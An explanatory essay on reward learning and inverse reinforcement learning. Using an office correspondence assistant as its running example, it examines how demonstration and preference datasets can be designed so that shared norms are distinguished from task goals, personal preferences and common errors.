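# Designing demonstration and feedback datasets so that shared human norms can be identified

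## Learning goals from behaviour and choices, and why one dataset fits many goals

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people are pursuing, either from records of their behaviour or from their judgements about the behaviour of others. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. For example, many people can write a considerate email or pick the more considerate of two, even though nobody has a formula for considerateness. The system then acts on what it has inferred, often in situations the data did not cover.

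Those records mix norms, task goals, personal preferences and mistakes. Suppose an office trains a software assistant to handle some of its correspondence, using the past work of its staff. Nobody on the staff passes on confidential messages. This is a norm, a standard of conduct that people in a group hold one another to, whatever task each is doing. Each employee also has a task goal, which is what they are trying to achieve in a particular job, such as booking a venue or answering a supplier. Some employees like short replies and others don't care. This is a personal preference, something one person wants and others need not want. Sometimes somebody attaches the wrong file by mistake. The assistant should keep the confidentiality norm in every job, take up a new task goal with each job, write short replies for the people who like them, and not copy the mistakes. The emails have no labels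 separating these, so whether the assistant can work out which is which depends on which differences between jobs, people and circumstances the records contain.

### Behaviour as the pursuit of reward

The standard model of a person acting step by step is the Markov decision process. Its environment consists of states (the ways things can stand, such as an unread message or a finished draft), actions, and dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. The model adds a reward function, which represents what the person is pursuing by giving each state or action a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the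 expected total of discounted rewards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, the person a system learns from, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the data as a log of states, actions and next states with the rewards missing. Economists have long worked on the same problem. They try to infer workers' preferences from the job offers that workers accept, or the weight that physicians put on risk from the treatments they choose. Kang proves that the economists' usual model and a common machine-learning one are the same under matching assumptions about noise.

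People do not always take the best action, so many methods treat their choices as noisy. These methods assume that a demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each action's long-run value. Other methods assume that the demonstrator always takes the best action.

### Choices between answers

A demonstration needs someone who can do the job. A comparison asks for less: an annotator, a person who compares or rates outputs, looks at two of them and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into rewards. For two outputs y and y′,

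P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the assistant drafts two replies to a client, a polite one with reward 2 and a curt one with reward 1. The rewards differ by 1, so annotators should pick the polite reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, or roughly 73 times in 100. Working backwards from 73 wins in 100, a learner can infer that the rewards differ by about 1, but not whether they are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

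Developers of language models use both kinds of data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for OpenAI and first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the developers fitted a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather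 than any broader set of "human values".

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. A recent survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents the three-stage procedure as the standard one. In its notation, the prompt is the state and the response is the action, and many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem. The leading companies no longer rely on comparisons alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers, but it also describes training towards the values in a written constitution.

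### What unlimited data would settle

A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, except for differences that never affect behaviour. It is partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

Differences that never affect behaviour are exempt because failing to tell them apart does no harm. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that someone who always acts optimally will behave the same in every environment if we add a constant to all the rewards or multiply them all by a positive number. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which we get by subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3.

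Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when the remaining ambiguity does harm. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would have produced exactly the same unlimited data lead to the same result in the intended use. Otherwise, the data cannot support that use. So the same dataset can be good enough for imitating the staff in their present office but not for predicting what they would do in another.

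### Why one job in one office cannot fix the reward

The crudest alternative to the true reward is zero everywhere. It makes every action equally good, so any record of behaviour counts as optimal, including the record of an office in which nobody leaks information. Amin and Singh note that zero still fits after any number of experiments in any number of environments. We can rule it out by assuming either that the staff want something or that their choices are noisy. Under noisy choice, people with nothing to gain would act at random, and office workers mostly do not act at random.

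Plenty of less silly candidates survive. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. That yields an answer, but it adds no evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much stays open when the demonstrator chooses noisily and the learner knows the policy perfectly. For any numbers v(s) that we care to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and v as the long-run value of each state:

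f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

Here π is the observed policy, T is the dynamics, λ is the amount of noise, and the sum is over next states s′. Counting the unknowns gives the same conclusion. With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. That leaves five numbers free, one for each state.

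The last two terms of the formula are a form of potential shaping, which is easiest to see on its own. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states where the job is over, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms cancel because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every path from that state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping does not change the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the decision process.

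In the office example, an employee has to answer a supplier, and the answer is in a confidential message. She can forward the message, which finishes the job immediately, or she can draft a summary without the confidential parts and then send it. Suppose she values finishing the job at 5 and a leak at −10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are −10 at the start, −20 once the draft is ready and 0 at the end.

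| Action | Reward she acts on | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the confidential message | −5 | 5 |
| Draft a clean summary | 0 | −8 |
| Send the summary | 5 | 25 |

Under her own reward, drafting and sending is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and forwarding is worth −5. Under the shaped reward, drafting and sending is worth −8 + 0.9 × 25 = 14.5, and forwarding is worth 5. The margin is 9.5 in both cases, so the two columns predict the same choices, including her mistakes, and no recording of her at this job, however long, can distinguish them. But the shaped column gives a positive reward to the leak and a negative one to the careful step, so anyone who tried to infer the norm from it would infer the opposite.

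This does no damage as long as the assistant stays in the same office, but it can cause errors in transfer, the use of a learned reward in tasks or environments absent from the data. Suppose a second office has a mail system that files drafts away unsent, so that the job ends when the draft is done. On the employee's own reward, drafting (0) still beats forwarding (−5), because the employee would rather leave the supplier waiting than leak the message. An assistant that has carried over the shaped rewards scores drafting at −8 and forwarding at 5, so it forwards the message. This does not contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, because their result requires the shaping terms to follow the new dynamics, and the assistant has only the final numbers, which depend on the old office's dynamics. For rewards that may depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result, that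 wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any expected value in the new one.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations can, under strong assumptions. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided that annotators compare stretches of behaviour of every length and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If annotators see only complete runs from a starting state, the comparisons can't rule out some potential shaping. Annotators who never make errors leave even more rewards possible, because their choices show only the order of the options. The size of the difference in reward between two options has to be inferred from how often annotators choose the worse one, and we shouldn't expect real errors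 to follow the formula that closely.

Language-model data fall well short of that ideal, since annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Suppose one prompt asks for a client's confidential figures, and the discreet answer has reward 2 and the answer that leaks them has reward 0. Another prompt asks for a meeting time, and the polite answer has reward 1 and the curt one 0. Adding 50 to both rewards for the first prompt changes no comparison, and each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a different constant in the same way.

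Rafailov and colleagues also prove that equivalent rewards give the same optimal policy in the reinforcement-learning stage, so this ambiguity is harmless for a model that only has to answer each prompt well. It matters when judging whether the leak was worse than the curtness, because the two scores are measured from unrelated zero points. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general rule for a fixed set of items: comparisons must link the items to one another before their values can be known even up to a single shared constant.

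### More data or different data

Small samples also leave every learner with ordinary uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with the ambiguity above. Suppose every leaking reply in the office's comparison data is also long, and every discreet reply is short. Annotators choose the discreet, short reply 88 times in 100, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means a reward gap of 2. The data fit equally well if the penalty is 2 for leaking, 2 for length, or 1 for each. Going from ten comparisons to a million would turn a rough estimate of the gap into one accurate to a couple of decimal places, but the learner would know no more about how to divide the gap between leaking and length.

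Asking annotators to choose between a short reply that leaks and a long one that doesn't would show whether they penalise leaking, length or both. They should choose the long reply 88% of the time if the penalty is all for leaking, 12% if it is all for length, and 50% if it is split evenly. The existing dataset could not answer this question because it lacked the necessary combination of length and leaking. Statisticians say that data has overlap when all the relevant combinations are present.

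Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, make the same distinction for Markov decision processes. They found that the best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. With five pieces of feedback in one small environment, demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards most, because a single demonstration rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most. They also show that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity, some of which they describe as "structural rather than data-driven".

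Amin and Singh illustrate how one dataset can fit many goals with an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x, which runs through square y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is slightly rewarding too. Moving the walls will help tell these apart in a way that watching the same walk again won't. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes with several settings of the standard method, and the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square. Cao and colleagues later proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, a result that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes as its starting point. When no second environment is available, a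 learner can still track its uncertainty about the reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for language models by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, whose spread measures the ambiguity.

Even if the assistant recovered the employee's reward, the office would still not know which part of it is the norm. Suppose the assistant learned that forwarding the message is worth exactly −5 to her, made up of 5 for the finished job minus 10 for the leak. The penalty of 10 might come from a rule that the whole staff follow, from this client's request for discretion in this one job, or from the employee's own caution. All three explanations give the same total, so another thousand recordings of her answering the same supplier would not distinguish them.

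## What makes something a shared norm rather than a desire, a task goal or a common error

To tell whether the employee who would not leak the message was following a norm, we have to check whether she also guards confidences when doing other jobs (stability across tasks) and whether her colleagues guard them too (sharing across people). A norm should pass both tests, because people hold one another to it whatever each of them is doing.

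### What the two tests let through

Checking only whether a behaviour is stable across tasks, or only whether people share it, is misleading. An employee who likes short replies writes them to suppliers, clients and the canteen, so her preference is stable across tasks, but it is not a norm. Everyone who pays a supplier enters an invoice number, because the payment system rejects the form without one. In a dataset containing only payments, everyone would share this behaviour, but the same people don't do it when they book a venue.

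Errors and desires that everyone shares can pass both tests without being norms. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline, an example of the planning fallacy. If all the staff underestimate how long work takes, they deliver late in every job, and an assistant that mistook this for a norm would hold back finished work. Shared desires pass the tests too. *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) points out that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would keep doing so if everyone else stopped.

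| Conduct | Stable across tasks | Shared across people | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping confidences | Yes | Yes | A norm |
| Writing short replies | Yes | No | A personal preference |
| Entering the invoice number | No | Yes | A demand of the task |
| Delivering late | Yes | Yes | A common error |
| Wearing a coat in winter | Yes | Yes | A desire that everyone has |

### Preferences that depend on other people

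Scholars disagree about what else a norm needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* reports that some equate norms with recurrent behaviour and others with beliefs about what people should do. Bicchieri thinks that neither is enough. She calls a rule for some type of situation a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies there and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The conditions are that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that they believe enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they also believe that those others might punish or reward them.

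In Bicchieri's situations, people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Suppose two salespeople can each share their notes on clients or keep them private. If both share, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, that person gains nothing and the other gains 4. Somebody who cares only about these gains will always keep their notes private. A follower of a sharing norm ranks the outcomes differently, from best to worst: both share, neither shares, only the colleague shares, only the follower shares. If we score these outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and call the chance that the colleague shares q, sharing is worth 4q + (1 − q) and keeping the notes private is worth 2q + 3(1 − q). The norm follower therefore shares when q is above one half.

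The same person may share notes in an office where most people do and keep them to themselves in an office where few do. Records from one office can't show that this preference depends on what people expect of one another. To show this, the data must include people whose expectations differ, or the same people before and after their expectations change.

A norm can also exist without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had a norm of returning favours. They repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to return. Their behaviour mostly shows them avoiding the obligation.

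Moral convictions are not social norms on this account, because a person who refuses to kill would refuse even if others did not. They count under the broader definition of a norm, provided that people hold one another to them. The broader definition suits the office assistant better, because the assistant should keep confidences whether the staff do so from conviction or because colleagues expect it. The staff's reason still matters for predicting what they would do if they saw everyone else start leaking.

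### Three ways to write a norm down

The simplest formal model of a norm is a fixed term in everyone's reward function, such as −10 for a leak. People can then trade the norm against other rewards. An employee with that penalty would leak to finish a job worth 20, but not one worth 5.

A constraint rules out the leak however much the job is worth. If no job in the records is worth more than 5, the penalty and the constraint predict the same behaviour, so we need records of people refusing tempting options to tell them apart.

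Neither picture easily fits a norm such as "answer complaints within two days", because no single action breaks it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, treat a norm as a rule that classifies a person's whole history of states and actions, with 0 for compliance and 1 for violation. A prohibition forbids some effect at all times. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. How much people care is a separate matter, which enters through a cost C for breaking each rule:

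reward with norms = ordinary reward − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(history).

The sum runs over candidate rules ν, and P(ν) is the person's current belief that ν is in force. Suppose a new employee is 80% sure that the confidentiality rule is in force and assigns a penalty of 10 to breaking it. Her expected penalty for a leak is 8, so she won't leak to finish a job worth 5. If she were only 40% sure, the expected penalty would be 4 and she would leak.

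This account comes closest to Bicchieri's, because a norm is "in force" when nearly everyone complies, so the penalty grows with the belief that others comply. A fixed reward term can't depend on that belief. But the formula still leaves out the normative expectation, which is the belief that others think one ought to comply.

### What a reproach adds

A visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees somebody carry a tray across the room to a return point. That person may be following a norm or may just like tidying up. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) studies what people infer from such scenes. Its model has an actor, who complies or doesn't, and a judge, who sees a violation and either objects or stays silent. Each has a private desire about the outcome, but the norm, if it exists, applies to both.

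Tan and Ong compared three causal models people might have of how norms, desires and actions are related. In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. In the joint-effect model, it affects actions without changing what people want. In the desire-mediation model, it affects actions only by changing what people want.

Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online and gave each of them two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches unnoticed. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. For each story, some participants estimated how likely various desires and actions were with and without the norm, and Tan and Ong used these estimates to set the models' probabilities. About 50 others judged the norm and the desires after learning what the actor and the judge did. The table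 shows how well these judgements correlate with the conclusions of each model, including two cut-down models.

| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The correlations only weakly favor the fully connected model. Averaged over both stories, it beat the joint-effect model by just 0.939 to 0.931, and in the tray story it did no better than a model without norms. The direct questions provide stronger evidence. Participants thought that a norm would change what people wanted, which counts against the joint-effect model, and that it would change what people did even when their desires stayed the same, which counts against desire mediation.

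In both stories, the actor's violation lowered participants' belief in the norm, and an objection from the judge raised it again. We can see why this is reasonable by working through an example with invented numbers. Suppose a tray norm is as likely to exist as not, and people leave their trays 30% of the time if it exists and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing one abandoned tray then lowers the probability of the norm from 50% to 27%. If onlookers object 40% of the time when there is a norm and 5% of the time when there isn't, an objection is eight times as likely under the norm and raises the probability to 75%.

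This kind of evidence helps with exactly the cases that pass both tests, and records of compliance can't supply it. Nobody tells off a colleague for going without a coat, which suggests that wearing one isn't a shared norm. Managers and clients complain about late work and hardly ever about punctual work, which suggests that punctuality is a norm even though everyone tends to deliver late.

Reproaches can mislead too. Casey may object because Casey has to clear the tables, so it helps to have several critics, including some who lose nothing by the violation. A manager will also correct somebody for leaving out an invoice number, so we need to compare reproaches across tasks, just as we compare behaviour. Silence is ambiguous because, as Bicchieri notes, groups may not enforce their norms at all, private violations go unseen, and people may obey a rule most of them dislike because each thinks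 the others support it. A useful record would therefore identify who saw a violation and did nothing, and distinguish these cases from violations that nobody saw.

### Inferring rules from a group

Tan and Ong's participants considered one norm at a time. Oldenburg and Tan built software agents that choose among many possible norms while watching a group. They start from a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several agents acting at once, each with its own reward. To make a "norm-augmented" Markov game, they give each agent beliefs about which rules nearly everyone follows. An agent updates its belief in a set of rules N by Bayes' rule:

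P(N | history, new actions) ∝ P(new actions | history, N) × P(N).

To calculate the middle term, the learner predicts what the others would do if they pursued their own rewards while knowing and following N. If somebody walks past a neighbour's ripe apples without taking any, a property rule explains this much better than self-interest alone. Considering every combination of rules would take too long, so the learner updates its belief in each rule separately.

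Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river that needs regular cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer had 68 candidate rules to choose from. After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But longer observation led the newcomer to accept more false rules as well as more real ones, and the share of its accepted rules that were real fell from 47% after 75 steps to 32% after 300.

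Many of the false rules came from conduct that nobody had reason to engage in. The others kept cleaning the river, so it never became more than 55% dirty. The newcomer therefore never saw anyone move about when the river was that dirty, and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer also made the opposite error of doubting a real norm. Farmers were obliged to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to do it and often failed, and the newcomer's belief in this norm averaged only 0.4 at the end.

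The learner assumes that norms are shared and does not test whether they are. This lets it pool observations from different agents without inferring each agent's beliefs about the norms. But its hypotheses do not include one agent following a private rule, so it could not identify the office's confidentiality "norm" as one employee's caution. Punishments or reproaches might have exposed some of the false rules, but the experiments included neither.

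### Behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes by itself

All these methods assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the person's wants into behaviour, biases included. The behaviour we see is p(R). Even if we know this behaviour perfectly, it is compatible with any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that would produce it. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the same behaviour.

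Their poker example is less contrived. Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to the same call.

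Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want, because some absurd explanations are very short. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. In one absurd explanation, the person wants nothing and follows the behaviour anyway. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. We can also take any sensible explanation and flip both signs, so that the person has the opposite reward and tries to get as little of it as possible. This adds almost nothing to the length and predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so observing behaviour cannot distinguish it from the original explanation. The ambiguities that Amin and Singh studied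 are milder, because new environments can reduce them.

The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They reason that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the behaviour reflects those biases too, so a sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where we could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. The sign-flipping argument does not depend on this conjecture.

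This also applies to reproaches, because they are behaviour too. To treat complaints about late work as evidence of a punctuality norm, we have to assume that people usually complain about what they actually disapprove of. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions". People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of them.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes rational choice with some noise as the common starting assumption in economics and machine learning. A close fit to the data does not support this assumption, because if a person has some chance of taking every action, some reward makes their behaviour look like noisy rational choice whether or not they chose that way (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025).

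Weaker assumptions can also work. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and added either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the reward in some tasks. They simulated demonstrators on a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and measured how much of the true reward an agent could earn by pursuing the inferred one. On average, the agent earned 67% of the maximum when the learner assumed perfect choice and 80% when it assumed noisy choice. When the learner instead learned the demonstrator's planner, the agent earned about 86% with the near-optimality assumption and 90% with some known rewards, but only 3% with neither. Learning the planner did worse when the demonstrator had no biases, with the agent earning 87% using a planner learned from tasks with known rewards and 98% using an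 exact planner.

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind skidding or may not have noticed the ice. Researchers can study such mistakes directly when they already know what the driver wants. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) fixed what 1,000 simulated drivers wanted and estimated what each tended to overlook. They estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, although the penalty for hitting a car was ten times as large. In their model, drivers attend to whatever matters most for the plan, which mostly overrides a bias against noticing cars.

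A known bias can even help us infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so we learn nothing about the prizes from their path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so we can tell which one it is.

This suggests that a dataset should include some tasks whose goals we know independently, and should vary what people know. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could learn Alice's motives by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, though we would still rely on assumptions about her. The office could show its staff how long past jobs took. If they then promised later dates and met them, that would be good evidence that the lateness was a mistake.

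### Hard cases for the definitions

Some norms apply only in certain contexts. A client's figures no longer need to be kept confidential once the client has published them, and Bicchieri notes that a norm of returning favours may not cover a gift that was a bribe. The stability test should therefore compare only tasks where the norm is supposed to apply, or it will reject real norms. But if we can narrow the context as much as we like, a task requirement such as "enter the invoice number when paying a supplier" also passes the test. To distinguish such requirements from norms, we can ask whether people would still object to a breach if the task no longer depended on compliance. If the payment system began to find invoices automatically, nobody would mind a colleague leaving the number out, but people would still object to a leak that did the job no harm.

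Rules with triggers can specify the context in which a norm applies, but learning them takes more data. In Oldenburg and Tan's orchard, cleaners had to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and newcomers could learn this only from other cleaners. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced agents over several generations, a ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because agents had so few examples to learn from.

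A norm that nobody is tempted to break is even harder to identify. Suppose no employee ever has a reason to publish clients' home addresses. The records would then fit a strict ban, a penalty of any size, or no rule at all. Bicchieri's definition may not count this as a social norm, since it covers situations where interests conflict. On the broader definition, it is a norm if the staff would object to someone publishing the addresses. We could find out by asking them or by seeing how they react when it happens by accident. The norm matters for the assistant because publishing the addresses might one day help it speed up deliveries.

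Arbitrary rules can also be norms. If people in an office write the date first in email subject lines and correct anyone who doesn't, they are holding one another to a standard, even if it helps nobody. When Oldenburg and Tan started a group of agents with no norms, the agents still converged on shared rules, many of which had no function. A learner that discarded every rule that looked useless would therefore miss real norms, though recognizing a rule as a norm would not tell it whether the rule was worth following.

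## Varying the task: finding the part of the reward that stays fixed

A norm should hold whatever job a person is doing, so records of one person doing many jobs ought to help separate the norm from the goals of each job. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied the limits of this idea. They write a person's reward in each task as θ + R, where R is a task reward that the learner knows and θ is the part that stays the same in every task. The learner has to infer θ from the person's behaviour.

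In their example, rewarding a self-driving car for parking is easy, but a car rewarded only for parking might box in its neighbours. Courtesy to other drivers matters on every trip, so it belongs in θ, the part of the reward that stays fixed across tasks. A person's general preferences, such as a liking for short replies, also belong in θ, so varying the task can at best separate the task goals from the other influences on one person's behaviour.

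Knowing the task rewards also settles the scale of θ, because we can measure how much a leak matters in the same units as the job. The only remaining ambiguity is a harmless constant that we can add to every state's reward. Amin and colleagues remove it by choosing one neutral state and setting its value to 0.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues prove that if θ lies between −1 and 1 in every state, a learner who can choose the tasks needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ to within ε everywhere.

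The proof uses the same simple environment each time. In every state except the neutral one, the person can either stay or move to the neutral state and remain there. Staying in state s earns θ(s) + R(s) at each step, and leaving earns 0. She stays if the sum is positive and leaves if it is negative, so her choice shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s). The learner sets R(s) so that −R(s) is in the middle of the remaining range of possible values for θ(s), and each demonstration then halves that range.

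Take a state in which the employee is forwarding private messages, and suppose that θ there is −0.3.

| Task reward | Total | Her choice | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | Leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |

After n demonstrations the range has width 2/2ⁿ, so its midpoint is off by at most 1/2ⁿ. After ten demonstrations the error is at most 1/1024, just under 0.001.

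The learner can search all the states at once because the demonstrator's choice in one state has no effect on the others. In the same task, it can offer a reward of 0.25 for forwarding messages and −0.5 for writing short replies, and get an answer about each. Ten demonstrations are therefore enough whether there are five states or five thousand. But each demonstration here shows what she would do from every state. A recording of one working day starts in one state and provides one answer, so a real office would need many more recordings than the theorem suggests.

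The proof also assumes that she never makes mistakes. If she had left by accident in the second task, the search would have moved to the range from −1 to −0.5 and stayed there. Repeating each task several times would protect against random slips, but not against an error she makes consistently.

### When the tasks arrive in any order

An office assistant has to take the jobs that come in, so Amin and colleagues also study a learner that proposes how to do each job. The person checks the proposal and, only if it falls short by more than ε, shows what she would have done. Each correction counts as a mistake.

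Their algorithm keeps a set of candidates for θ in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, where d is the number of states apart from the neutral one. It acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid, c, were the true θ. Let x be the share of time that its proposal spends in each state, and x* the share in the person's demonstration. When the algorithm makes a mistake, x* beats x by more than ε under θ + R, but x is at least as good as x* under c + R. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes the task reward:

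(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the assistant's estimate for forwarding is −0.1 and the job adds 0.2. The total is 0.1, so the assistant forwards the message. The employee, whose θ is −0.3, would not have forwarded it, and her correction rules out every value above −0.1.

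In d dimensions, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a cut of at least 4.4% when d = 10. The algorithm never discards a candidate within ε/2 of the true θ in every state, so the volume cannot shrink forever. This limits the number of mistakes to at most 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε), which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,064 mistakes, however many jobs arrive.

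Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) mistakes. An opponent could ask about one state at a time and set the task reward so that, given everything the learner knows, the person is equally likely to stay or leave. Any learner would then be wrong about half the time. One pass through all d states causes about d/2 mistakes and halves each range, and the opponent can make about log(1/ε) passes.

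More recent papers prove limits on the total shortfall, the sum of how much worse each proposal was than the person's own choice. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) proved a limit of order d log T over T rounds. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced it to order √d for any number of rounds, which is the best possible. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same limit with an algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time.

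Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical resident who sees which treatment a senior physician picks for each patient but never hears the reasons. If the physician weighs 100 attributes, and we scale the vectors of weights and treatment attributes to length 1 or less, the resident's total shortfall stays below 130 over any number of patients. The model keeps the physician's weights fixed, but we can add a known task reward of limited size as another attribute of each option.

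### Doing well without knowing θ

A learner can make few mistakes and still know little about θ. If it keeps getting the same task, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again. Amin and colleagues guarantee that the learner has identified θ to within ε once no possible task could make it err. But we can't tell whether that condition holds just from the tasks that happened to arrive.

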